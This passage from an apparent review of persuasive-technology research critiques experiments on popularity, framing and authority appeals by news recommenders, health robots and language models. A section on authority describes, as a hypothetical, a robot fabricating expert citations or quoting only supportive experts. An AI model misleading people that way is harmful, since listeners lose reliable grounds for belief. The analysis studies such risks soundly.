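The box more than doubled the clicks, but the wording of the heading made almost no difference. "Most Popular news" did 1.5 per cent better than the neutral heading overall (p = 0.744). If the headings were equally effective, a difference at least this large would turn up about three times in four. The p-value for group popularity against the neutral heading was 0.213.

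One of the nine comparisons between headings was statistically significant. Inside the yellow box, the group heading got 6 per cent fewer clicks than the neutral one (p = 0.033). This is more likely to be noise than a small backfire (a change against the direction the persuader intended), because each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and the group heading got more clicks than the neutral one when there was no box.

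How small an effect could this experiment have detected? One of the peer reviewers of Gena and colleagues, whose comments the journal published, asked them to show that the test was powerful enough. They calculated that they needed between 37 and 1,541 participants and pointed to their 16,134 sessions. But their statistical tests compared clicks story by story, and there were only a few dozen stories. (The paper gives 32 without the box and 42 with it, though its totals and averages match only if there were 41 of each.)

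Each heading received about 1,650 clicks. By a rough calculation, if every click were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 7 per cent between two headings. Several clicks may come from one reader, so the real margin of error is wider. The experiment makes a large benefit from "Most Popular news" unlikely but does not rule out a benefit of a few per cent.

The popularity claims were also false. Gena and colleagues gave every story a popularity score:

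> score = 0.3 × share of all views + 0.7 × share of all daily Facebook shares

They then recommended the three stories with the lowest scores, because readers had probably already seen the popular ones on the home page. The heading "Most Popular news" therefore appeared above the least popular news on the site. The comparison between headings is still fair, since the same stories appeared under each. But a regular reader who had seen the day's big stories could have noticed that the heading was wrong, which makes this a weak test of honest appeals to popularity. The group heading had a similar problem, because it described what readers of "this news" had also read, but the recommendations were the same on every page.

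The second evaluation, in the spring of 2019, tested framing over 20,933 sessions. Half of the time the heading was "This week's featured news", which the researchers call a positive frame. Otherwise it was "Featured news only available until", followed by the date of the next Saturday, which they call a negative frame because it suggests a loss. Across the same 97 stories, the negative version received 1,504 clicks, 11 per cent more than the 1,349 for the positive version. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

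The deadline heading probably did attract extra clicks, but it is doubtful whether framing was the cause. Another peer reviewer suggested that the heading was really an appeal to scarcity. This is a good objection, because a deadline adds new information as well as changing the wording. Someone who meant to look at the stories next week now has a reason to click today. Gena and colleagues also didn't test a neutral heading, so they couldn't tell how much either version gained or lost compared with plain wording. They nonetheless conclude that the loss wording was more effective than "more neutral" sentences.

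The same reviewer's most serious complaint was that one reader could see several headings during the experiment, which "basically invalidates any conclusion". That seems too harsh, because the site used cookies to remember which heading each browser had received, and most readers were university employees who used the same office computer every day. Showing readers several headings would also tend to hide a real difference, so the problem casts more doubt on the null result for popularity than on the positive result for the deadline. The reviewer accepted the paper once its authors had addressed the comments.

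The second evaluation ended with a survey answered by 461 people, 85 per cent of them university staff. Only 37 per cent of respondents remembered seeing any recommendations. Gena and colleagues take this as a sign that the headings worked by the peripheral route, without conscious attention. It could equally mean that many people never read the headings, in which case the wording could not have persuaded them. The size of the yellow box's effect suggests that attracting attention mattered most.

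Gena and colleagues were surprised that the appeal to popularity failed, and offer several explanations. Their readers were highly educated. Headlines are easy to judge, and a wrong click does no harm, unlike choosing the wrong washing machine or camera. More than 80 per cent of visitors left after a single page, so most may never have considered reading a second story. People may also have learned to ignore popularity labels, as they do banner advertisements. The experiment doesn't test any of these explanations, but several would make the result specific to news.

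### InfoRob's eleven refusals

InfoRob is the only one of the three systems that argued for a claim and then asked users whether they agreed with it. Augello and colleagues wanted to reach people who opposed masks or vaccines, so they recruited in large Facebook groups and wrote directly to members who had criticised vaccination. They also spread the link through WhatsApp. Many critics refused to take part. By then most Italians had got used to masks, but the brief suspension of one vaccine had kept the vaccine debate alive.

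Of the 63 people who talked to InfoRob, four rejected masks and seven rejected vaccination. InfoRob argued only with people who refused, so it made about eleven arguments, an average of fewer than four for each technique. If some people refused both masks and vaccination, as few as seven people heard an argument.

After the conversation, participants rated six statements from 1 ("not at all agree") to 10 ("completely agree"). They covered masks and vaccines, and repeated the content of InfoRob's arguments. Augello and colleagues report the outcome in a bar chart without printed averages:

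- Framing: people who had heard the framed argument agreed with its statement more than the comparison group did.
- Authority: agreement was also higher among those who had heard the argument, and this was the clearest difference of the three.
- Popularity: agreement was lower among those who had heard the argument.

It is unclear who was in the comparison group. The text describes them only as people in the subgroup who were "not exposed to such techniques", which might mean participants who had accepted masks and vaccines from the start. But the chart divides people by whether they had heard the "same argumentation", and its ratings are low, which suggests that the comparison group was other refusers who had heard a different technique.

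If the comparison group was people who had already accepted the rules, they differed from refusers in the very opinion that the experiment measures. If it was other refusers, everyone in it had also heard an appeal, so the chart compares techniques with one another and not with a plain recommendation. Refusers who had heard the authority argument may also have rated its statement higher because it was familiar or contained a good reason. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody heard the same statement without the authority.

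Participants did not rate their agreement before the conversation either, so one group could score higher than another because it included one person with moderate views, without anyone having changed their mind. In the InfoRob test, people had reported what they intended to do, not what they agreed with.

The popularity statement about masks also included the claim that most people believe in them. A user could reject the statement because they doubted masks or because they doubted that claim. None of the other statements about masks mentioned who believed in them, so low agreement with the popularity statement may reflect doubt about the majority rather than about masks.

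Even with a perfect design, so few people could not have settled the matter. Suppose four people heard a technique and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5. This is a reasonable guess, because the participants' answers to two other questions on the same scale had standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the average then extends this far on either side:

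> 3.18 × 2.5 / √4 ≈ 4.0

The 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. If the four people's average was 4 out of 10, the true average for such people could be anywhere from the bottom of the scale to 8. The difference between two groups of four is even more uncertain, at about 4.3 points either way. To detect a one-point difference reliably, an experimenter would need about 100 people who refused vaccination in each group. If such people were as rare as in the InfoRob study, comparing just two groups would take about 1,800 participants.

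Augello and colleagues also describe the popularity result in two incompatible ways. In their results section, they report an effect "contrary to the persuasive intention", which would mean that the appeal backfired. In their discussion, they write that popularity "does not seem to have any efficacy", which would mean that agreement didn't change. The data can't establish either interpretation. The difference matters to a designer because an appeal that backfires leaves users more opposed than before, rather than just wasting a few seconds.

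The paper acknowledges much of this. It calls the evaluation exploratory and the analysis partial, and says there were too few refusers to draw definitive conclusions. Agreement among refusers remained low overall, and the paper infers that these techniques aren't enough by themselves to change an attitude. It nevertheless recommends leaving popularity out of future systems, although three or four conversations are weak evidence for that.

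The refusers also rated the dialogue's effectiveness at about 5 to 5.5 out of 10, whichever technique they had heard. Augello and colleagues call this "quite impressive" for a sceptical audience. But the ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, and a middling score from a handful of people who had agreed to talk to a health robot is weak evidence that the robot persuaded them.

### The allergy role-play

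InfoRob's role-play about a mask allergy is a sounder comparison, since all 63 participants took part in it. The program randomly assigned some of them to the open-minded robot, which gave advice for people who can't wear a mask.

Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much putting themselves in the allergic person's place had helped them re-evaluate their views. The average was above 7.5 with the open-minded robot and lower with the other robot. With about 30 people in each group and the same standard deviation as before, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points, compared with more than 4 for the arguments.

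The meaning of the rating is less clear. Almost all of these people already accepted masks, so they had little room to move towards InfoRob's position. Someone who ended up thinking the mask rule should have more exceptions could also have given a 9. Participants also had to judge their own change of mind, and polite ones might have given a generous score to a robot that seemed considerate.

Augello and colleagues conclude that storytelling makes the dialogue more persuasive, but only when the robot follows virtue ethics. Their experiment can't show that storytelling had this effect, because every conversation with InfoRob included the role-play. It does suggest that people respond well to a robot that offers a way around a problem it has raised. Participants may have liked the practical advice as much as any impression that the robot was open-minded.

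### Does popularity fail when machines use it?

The claim that appeals to popularity don't work in technology has grown stronger with each retelling. Lieto and Vernero called their result unexpected and planned to repeat the test with a less academic group. Gena and colleagues found popularity ineffective "at least in a news-recommendation context" and described the wider question as open to debate. In his later review of the three studies, Lieto drops these limits and says that a growing literature shows no effect of the argument "in the technological domain". He also states the positive findings more strongly in a lecture abstract, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of the Design of Persuasive Technologies*, where he describes the techniques as successfully tested in news recommendation and persuasive robots.

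The literature that Lieto cites does not all point that way. The review lists four papers by other researchers as agreeing that popularity is ineffective. Gena and colleagues, with Lieto among them, had cited three of those same papers as evidence that popularity works:

- Gkika and Lekakos (2014) found that explanations based on social proof, like those based on authority, changed people's intention to watch a recommended film.
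- Zhu and Huberman (2014) found that people who had chosen between two items often switched when they learned which one others preferred.
- Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) found that Twitter users were more likely to accept a suggestion to follow someone if that person was popular.

The fourth, a study of Twitter by Cataldi and Aufaure, is the only one that both papers cite as a reason for scepticism. Gena and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in which showing download counts pushed listeners towards songs that were already popular. All of these effects occurred on computers, so it can't be a general rule that popularity fails in technology.

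Lieto's review also states that all three studies first observed people without any persuasion and then with it. This is true of the bookshop study and roughly true of the first news evaluation, which ran its neutral heading alongside the others. The framing test had no neutral heading, and InfoRob had no version that simply gave advice to people who refused.

Appeals to popularity did not help in any of the three tests, but the results are not fully independent or equally strong. Two come from people connected with the same university, and the bookshop and InfoRob results could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from the news site, where a false claim in a sidebar heading did not attract noticeably more clicks. A robot that tells a patient face to face what most people think is making a different kind of appeal. Only one of these experiments tried anything similar, and it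 did so on a web page with a few Italian participants.

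## Framing what the robot says

InfoRob warned users about what could happen without a mask, and a heading that gave a deadline got the news site extra clicks. Designers often choose loss frames like these because they expect people to care more about a loss than about an equal gain. This expectation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain how people choose between uncertain outcomes.

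### Why a loss should count for more

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, usually their present situation. A value function converts each gain or loss, x, into a number for how much it matters to them. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function from choices that 25 graduate students made between money gambles:

> v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain
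> v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

A gain of $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. A loss of $100 has a value of about −129.5, so losing the money matters 2.25 times as much as winning it.

The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar gained or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. A sure gain of $100 is worth 57.5, while an even chance of winning $200 is worth half of 105.9, or about 53, so people prefer the sure gain. A sure loss of $100 is worth −129.5, while an even chance of losing $200 is worth about −119, so they prefer to gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this doesn't change the preferences here. In the disease problem, people likewise switched from the sure option to the gamble when the options described deaths instead of lives saved.

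Whether a warning about going without a mask is 2.25 times as powerful as a promise about wearing one depends on the listener's reference point. If healthy visitors compare everything with their present health, wearing a mask keeps them where they are and going without one risks a loss. Both frames then describe the same loss, which the visitor either avoids or suffers. The loss frame has an advantage only if the gain frame makes people think of staying healthy as a gain, and a sentence about masks may not do that.

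Advice also usually describes only one option. Participants in the disease problem read about both programmes in full, whereas a robot that warns about going without a mask leaves the listener to work out what wearing one would do. The value function also describes how much people mind a loss they expect, and a visitor who thinks masks are useless expects no loss from refusing one.

Health researchers drew a subtler prediction from prospect theory. Since people take more risks to avoid losses, loss frames should suit risky behaviour such as cancer screening, which can bring bad news, and gain frames should suit safe behaviour such as using sunscreen. This argument uses "risk" in two senses. In prospect theory, an option is risky if its possible outcomes vary widely, for better or worse. Screening may be frightening, but people often go to become less uncertain about their health. When Anthony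 Cox, Dena Cox and Gregory Zimet tested the prediction in 2006, people thought products for detecting disease were no riskier than products for preventing it, and the expected framing effects did not appear.

### How framed advice performs without a robot

Gain and loss frames are, on average, almost equally persuasive. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) combined 53 studies with 9,145 participants and found that loss frames did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.04. An earlier review by O'Keefe and Jensen, of messages about preventing disease, combined 93 studies with 21,656 participants and found a correlation of 0.03 in favour of gain frames. If about half of an audience follows some advice, a correlation of 0.04 means that 52 per cent follow it with the better frame and 48 per cent with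 the worse one.

Each of these small averages depends heavily on one topic. The advantage of gain frames for prevention came from messages about dental hygiene, such as flossing, where the correlation was 0.15. The advantage of loss frames for detection came from messages about breast cancer.

Reviews of topics that a health robot might discuss also haven't found a clear advantage for gain or loss frames. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found no significant difference across 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, which covers 19 studies, found at most a weak advantage for loss frames. *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection* found a correlation of −0.02, in favour of loss frames, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.02, which is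 narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny average difference.

The evidence on exercise is less settled. In *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a meta-analysis of studies of inactive adults, gain frames did better than loss frames by 0.10 standard deviations for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. Neither difference was significant, but the interval for behaviour ran from −0.04 to 0.34, so a modest benefit is possible. One trial, *Comparing Gain- and Loss-Framed Messages on Intent to Exercise in Adults*, showed 259 people over 40 a video about either the benefits of exercise or the drawbacks of not exercising, with equivalent facts in each. The two groups' intentions to exercise did not differ significantly.

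An average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) examined this possibility across 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including the choice of frame. The average effect of a typical choice was a correlation of about 0.10. The prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects a new study might find, included both positive and negative values.

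Suppose gain frames do better than loss frames by 0.03 on average, but the true effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 0.10 (an invented figure). The prediction interval then runs from about −0.17 to 0.23, and a designer who always used gain frames would be choosing the worse frame for about 38 per cent of messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying several conditions, such as the type of audience or behaviour, did not solve this problem.

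Two equally ineffective frames can also be mistaken for effective ones if a study has no comparison group that sees no message. In *The Association between Message Framing and Intention to Vaccinate*, the average intention score was 4.0 among people who read a loss-framed message about hepatitis A vaccination, 3.9 among those who read a gain-framed message, and 4.0 among those who read no message. Readers noticed the frames, since they rated the gain-framed messages as more positive, but neither frame increased their intention to be vaccinated.

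Loss frames may do better when people have something definite to lose. Kirchler, of the Energy Institute at Johannes Kepler University, studied households that could earn lottery tickets for a €3,000 prize by saving electricity. Describing the reward in terms of losses reduced weekly consumption by 7.7 per cent, while the gain version had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Unlike people who only receive advice from a robot, these households had points to keep or lose and a fixed level of consumption to compare themselves with, so their situation was much closer to the one prospect theory describes.

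### Gain and loss frames from robots

Few controlled experiments have had a robot give the same advice in both frames. The most direct test is a master's thesis, Yang's (2026) *Persuasive Design in Social Robot-Based Dietary Supplement Recommendation*, in which Pepper recommended supplements to 60 university students. Each student completed one round with a gain frame and one with a loss frame. Yang also varied how openly Pepper explained its recommendations and how human-like it seemed.

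The frame had no significant effect on how good the students thought the recommendations were. They noticed the loss-framed sentences more, but often took them for general health reminders. In interviews, they talked about whether a product met the need, whether Pepper's reasons were clear, and practical matters such as safety and convenience. They were also choosing for fictional family members, so they risked no loss themselves.

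By a rough calculation, an experiment in which 60 people hear both versions can reliably detect a difference of at least about 0.36 standard deviations. The gain-frame advantage for prevention messages is a correlation of 0.03, equivalent to only 0.06 standard deviations. Yang's experiment would therefore have missed an effect of the usual size, so it gives no reason to think that framing works differently for robots.

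In a larger experiment, reported in *Here Comes the Bad News*, Hoorn and Winter (2017) showed 134 people a video of Alice, a robot with a girl's face, giving a patient a diagnosis of a rheumatic disease. They compared the responses with those of 115 people who had watched a human doctor in an earlier study. With the human doctor, the frame changed people's expected quality of life by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and their rating of the message by about one point. With the robot, the differences were 0.2 and 0.1, and neither was significant. People's intention to follow the robot's treatment advice averaged about 5.6 with either frame.

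The two frames contained different news, so these findings are weak evidence that people ignore a robot's framing. In the positive version, the test results were good and the medication would probably improve the patient's quality of life. In the negative version, the test results were bad and quality of life would probably get worse, or at least not improve.

The ratings are also hard to believe. People expected the same quality of life, 3.2 out of 7, whether the robot predicted that it would improve or deteriorate. With the human doctor, people expected a better quality of life after bad news than after good news. Hoorn and Winter point out that this reverses the original finding, and suspect that the earlier researchers analysed the scale incorrectly. A simpler possibility is that the scale, which had only two questions, did not measure what it was meant to.

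Other experiments come close to testing gain and loss frames but vary something else. He, Jazizadeh and Arpan, in *Voice-based Proactive Smart Home Assistants Nudging Occupants for HVAC Energy-Saving Behaviors*, had a simulated Amazon Echo ask 307 people whether it could raise the thermostat setting on a summer's day to save energy. Acceptance rose by 16 per cent between people's first and final answers, after the assistant continued the conversation. This is evidence about following up a request, not about gains and losses. *Effects of Perceived Agency and Message Tone* varied whether a virtual fitness trainer's messages had a positive or negative tone. Some of the robot experiments cited in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* tested positive and negative feedback on people's energy use. Criticism differs from a loss frame because it judges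 what someone has already done, while a loss frame describes the result of a choice they still have to make.

### Framing an explanation

A robot can also frame an account of its own behaviour. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, first asked 348 people why a robot or a human, both named Ray, had acted as they did in a moral dilemma. They sorted the answers into five rules: help yourself, help others, do what is logical, do what is good and do what is normal.

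Another 410 people watched a video in which the robot gave one of these rules as its guide to behaviour, then judged seven morally ambiguous acts, such as cheating at trivia to get even with a competitor who was cheating. The rule had no significant overall effect on how good people thought the acts were (p = 0.103), how responsible they held the robot (p = 0.599) or how trustworthy they found it (p = 0.531).

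The biggest difference was for a story in which Ray harmed someone to protect friends. People rated this act's goodness 3.3 out of 7 when Ray's rule was to help others and 4.3 when the rule was to be logical, but Banks and Koban found no significant difference between any two rules. Harming someone may look hypocritical after a promise to help people.

They repeated the experiment with the robot in the room, but the pandemic stopped them after 76 students, or about 15 for each rule. The rule affected one of the seven ratings of responsibility. Students held Ray less responsible for catching a bully in the bully's own trap when Ray's rule was to do what is normal (4.0, against 5.1 to 5.7 for the other rules). With seven independent tests, there is about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so this is weak evidence that the rule mattered.

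Many participants hadn't taken in the frame. When asked which rule Ray followed, a third of the online participants and half of the students chose a rule other than the one Ray had given. Banks and Koban suggest that people's existing ideas about robots may outweigh a brief statement, or that people don't regard a robot as a credible source on its own behaviour because they think of its programmer.

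A designer can't infer from this that loss-framed advice will fail, because an explanation of something the robot has already done succeeds if people judge the robot more kindly, while advice has to change listeners' own opinions or plans. Banks and Koban also use "framing" in a broader sense, common in communication research, of emphasising some aspects of a situation over others. Their five rules are different claims about Ray's motives, and a listener could believe one and reject another. Language models that recast a policy to fit a listener's moral values also use framing in this broader sense.

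### Emotional wording from language models

A designer can ask a language model to make any sentence more emotional. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes bad arguments harder to recognise. The researchers took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 of each of five types, including appeals to popularity. Four language models then wrote 800 emotional versions. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them play. Other versions included a personal story or loaded words such as "tragically".

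Three people labelled each argument with the type of fallacy, if they saw one, and the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss a type of fallacy or see it where it isn't. The score fell 14.5 per cent, from 0.563 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the emotional ones. People recognised about 91 per cent of the original arguments as fallacious, but only about 86 per cent of the emotional ones.

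Yet making a flaw harder to identify is evidently not enough to make an argument persuasive. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. The average rating for all the arguments was 1.67 out of 5, so people could tell that something was wrong even when they couldn't name it. Loaded words reduced accuracy the most for three of the four models, but arguments containing them were slightly less convincing than the originals.

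The emotions that people felt were more clearly linked to their judgements. Accuracy was 0.28 among people who felt fear and 0.34 among those who felt sadness, compared with 0.44 for no emotion and 0.53 for enjoyment. People who felt any of the three emotions also gave higher ratings for convincingness. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness weaken people's scrutiny, while enjoyment makes them more receptive without weakening it. But the experimenters did not assign the emotions, and someone may feel afraid because they already find a warning convincing.

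There are other reasons to be cautious about the drop in accuracy. In an early check, the models preserved the original fallacy in only 89 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues then dropped the technique that often changed the reasoning, but some altered arguments probably remained, and a reader who labelled one of these correctly would have been marked wrong. Some stories also added reasons to believe the claim. For example, in an argument for the paranormal, the model's story about a haunted hotel included "compelling evidence" recorded by the narrator's friends. Since every original argument was fallacious, the experiment can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at telling good arguments from bad or just less willing to call anything a fallacy.

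Ordinary gain and loss frames may also work partly through emotion. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis with 5,772 participants, found that gain frames increased positive emotions by 0.31 standard deviations and loss frames increased negative ones by 0.22. Each frame was more persuasive when it produced the matching emotion. A robot's loss-framed warning could therefore persuade people by frightening them, which is a problem for experimenters who want to know whether the frame works without an added threat.

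### A clean test

To test framing alone, an experimenter needs versions that contain the same information and no extra threat, including a neutral one. For the waiting-room robot, every version could begin: "Please wear a mask. Out of 100 visitors, 10 catch the virus with masks and 18 without." Only the next sentence would change. The figures are again invented:

| Version | Final sentence |
|---|---|
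| Neutral | "The difference is 8 infections." |
| Gain frame | "Wearing masks prevents 8 infections." |
| Loss frame | "Not wearing masks causes 8 more infections." |

A listener can work out each final sentence from the numbers, so none of them adds a reason or a threat. The neutral version is the control. Without it, the experimenter could compare the two frames with each other but not with plain wording.

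The robot's delivery has to stay the same too. According to *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of about 38 studies, designers have also tried to make robots more persuasive by having them make eye contact, move closer to users and personalise what they say. If Pepper leaned forward only during the warning, the experiment would be testing posture as well as wording. Fixed sentences are safer than ones improvised by a language model, and a question at the end can check whether people noticed the frame. The experimenter should also test several pieces of advice, because one frame may work better for masks and another for exercise.

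Sample size is the hardest requirement to meet. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.04 takes about 4,900 people for each comparison between two versions, which is feasible for a chatbot study but not for a laboratory with one robot. With about 175 people per version, a laboratory could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect that O'Keefe and Jensen found for disease detection.

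## Citing experts and research

Citing an authority tells the listener that an expert, an institution or a body of research supports the claim, whereas a gain or loss frame can leave the listener with the same information as plain wording. How much the citation should change the listener's mind depends on the authority's reliability, and on whether the robot would have found somebody to cite even if the claim were false.

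### What an expert's word is worth

Logic has little to say about most everyday arguments, as *Rational argument, rational inference* points out. "The WHO recommends it" doesn't prove that masks work, but it isn't irrelevant either. In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed probability theory as a better standard for judging such arguments. On their approach, an expert's statement is a piece of evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its effect on a listener's belief:

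> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gives the claim before hearing the expert, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would assert it if it were false.

Suppose a visitor to the clinic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that masks reduce the spread of a virus. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. An expert who would assert the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false has a likelihood ratio of 9:

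> posterior odds = 0.43 × 9 ≈ 3.86
> posterior probability = 3.86 / (1 + 3.86) ≈ 79 per cent

A celebrity who knows nothing about viruses is equally likely to praise masks whether they work or not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the visitor's belief should stay at 30 per cent. The celebrity may still make the advice more memorable or likeable, but neither is a reason to believe it. Some sources should lower the visitor's belief. If the visitor thinks a source would make the claim 40 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing it from that source should lower the visitor's belief from 30 per cent to 22 per cent.

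Walton's critical questions fit into this calculation. Doubts about an expert's knowledge, field or honesty bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Asking whether other experts agree brings in more evidence. A second expert who is just as reliable and reached the same view independently would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the visitor's belief from 79 to 97 per cent. A second expert who only repeats the first adds no evidence. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter announced that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes, and other scientists repeated the figure until 1956. Anyone who counted those scientists as independent witnesses would have become very confident in a wrong number. Some textbooks even printed 24 next to photographs that showed the correct number, 23.

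In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) turned Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, with separate variables for the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it, and their ratings broadly agreed with the network's predictions. This suggests that people treat expert opinion as evidence of varying quality rather than simply deferring to it. It doesn't show that they choose the right experts. Someone who believes the WHO would recommend masks whatever the evidence showed can ignore its advice and still be reasoning in line with Bayes' theorem, even if that belief is false.

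### When the robot chooses the expert

The visitor hears the robot's report of what the WHO said, and the robot might have made it up. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows how a listener can allow for an unreliable messenger by averaging over the possibilities that the messenger is reliable and that it isn't.

Let r be the probability, in the visitor's opinion, that the robot reports the expert faithfully. Suppose that otherwise it would cite support whatever the truth. With the expert from the last example, the likelihood ratio becomes:

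> (0.9 × r + 1 − r) / (0.1 × r + 1 − r)

| Chance that the robot is faithful (r) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after this expert | Belief if the expert were infallible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 79% | 100% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 67% | 81% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 43% | 46% |
| 0% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

A visitor who is sure that the robot would cite support in any case learns nothing from the citation, however eminent the expert. Even a 10 per cent chance that the robot is unfaithful lowers belief by 12 percentage points. The last column shows that distrust also limits how much a better expert can raise belief, an effect Hahn and colleagues describe as a levelling-off. If visitors trust the robot only half the time, replacing a good expert with an infallible one raises their belief only from 43 to 46 per cent, so the designer would do better to make the robot more trustworthy.

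A robot can also mislead people by choosing which real experts to quote. Suppose ten experts have independently given an opinion on masks, and the robot searches for one who supports them. If masks don't work, each expert still has a 10 per cent chance of endorsing them, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If masks do work, the robot is almost certain to find a supporter. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, so the visitor's belief should rise only to 40 per cent, even though the expert is as reliable as before. This is a serious problem for any robot that argues for only one side, as InfoRob did. A robot could reduce it by reporting what most of the relevant experts say, or by telling visitors when the experts don't support a precaution.

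What the robot leaves out can also matter. Hahn and two colleagues found that weak praise can harm a claim, even though Bayes' theorem seems to imply that positive information can only help. This effect is known as being "damned by faint praise". In their example, a reference letter describes a university applicant only as punctual and polite, and readers reasonably infer that the referee had nothing better to say. The effect depends on who is speaking, because silence about the applicant's academic ability is more informative from someone who should know about it than from someone who wouldn't. Similarly, a robot that quotes the WHO as saying that masks are comfortable could leave a visitor wondering why it didn't quote the WHO on whether they work.

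### How people respond to a better source

Hahn and colleagues tested how people combine a source with the evidence it reports. In their first experiment, 97 school students studying psychology in South Wales read short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one dialogue, Dave says that a drug is safe because either one or fifty experiments found no side effects. When asked where he read this, he names either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other person should be, from 0 to 10. Each student saw every combination of source and evidence once, with a different topic each time.

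The published statistics imply that naming the better source raised the ratings by about 2.9 points on average, while reporting fifty experiments instead of one raised them by about 1.8. The extra experiments added about 2.3 points when the source was reliable and about 1.3 when it was a junk email. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which evidence counts for less when it comes from a poor source. The comparison between sources is extreme, however, because few designers would have a robot cite a junk email. The experiment also had no version in which Dave gave no source.

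The second experiment measured people's own beliefs. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 students at Cardiff University how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, from 0 to 10, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the same junk email address. It had three versions, with 20 students for each combination of version and source:

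| Message | Main content | Extra belief change when the watchdog sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Ingredients and results of "independent scientific tests" | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Weak | Praise from a football team and a tennis player | 1.8 |
| Very weak | The drink's bubbles and its name | 0.9 (not significant) |

(The differences in the last column are again calculated from the published statistics.)

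The watchdog's name made a clear difference only to the message with the athletes' praise. The strong message included test results, so its readers may not have needed a reputable sender. This suggests that an authority helps most when the rest of the argument is neither strong nor very weak, but with 20 students in each group, the evidence is limited.

The messages themselves also appealed to authority, one with scientific tests and the other with athletes, so the experiment is relevant to a robot that has to choose between citing research and citing a celebrity. The message with scientific tests changed beliefs by about 1.9 points more than the one with athletes when the source was the junk email, but there was no significant difference when the source was the watchdog. A trusted messenger may therefore make a celebrity's praise seem more meaningful than it is. However, the message with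 scientific tests also included a lot of other information, such as the amount of glucose in the drink, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of citing research.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that both experiments support the Bayesian account. The first is the better test, because in the second they accept either of two patterns as support: the source can matter more as the evidence gets stronger, or less if belief is already close to its limit. Yet the highest average belief among the watchdog's readers was 7.6 out of 10, which doesn't look like a limit. They suggest that readers didn't fully trust even the watchdog, which would limit belief in the same way as in the table for robots. This is possible, but they didn't measure that trust.

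There is a similar problem with their explanation of why people usually change their minds less than they should under Bayes' theorem. In the standard experiment, a researcher draws coloured chips from a bag, and participants estimate which of several bags it is. If one bag is 80 per cent red and the other 80 per cent blue, a red chip should raise belief in the mostly red bag from 50 to 80 per cent. People typically move less. Hahn and colleagues point out that the participants may distrust the researcher, who has often fixed the draws in advance. If so, their caution is sensible, and people who doubt an experimenter could well doubt a robot. But a theory can fit almost any degree of caution if researchers choose the amount of distrust after seeing the results.

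Research on the two routes to persuasion instead treats the source and the arguments as alternatives. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students consider a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some students believed that it came from a national commission on higher education, and others from a class at a local high school. The students relied mainly on the source when the exam would start too late to affect them, and mainly on the quality of the arguments when it might affect them. The Bayesian account can accommodate this result, since it makes sense to read the arguments closely when the decision matters and to trust a good source when it doesn't. On either view, "The WHO recommends it" will probably have more influence on visitors who don't much care about masks than on those who have strong reasons for refusing them, who are the people a health robot most needs to persuade.

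### A robot that cites research to care workers

In the clearest experiment on a physical robot, citing research was the less successful of two persuasive strategies. Langedijk and Fischer (2025), in *Appeals to Expertise Make Robots Persuasive in Human-Robot Healthcare Interaction*, invited professional carers for the elderly to a laboratory, where a robot encouraged them to drink water. Dehydration is a common danger for old people, so the topic was part of the participants' work. The robot either referred to research or appealed to the carers' own professional knowledge. Langedijk and Fischer then measured how much water the participants drank and asked them to rate the robot.

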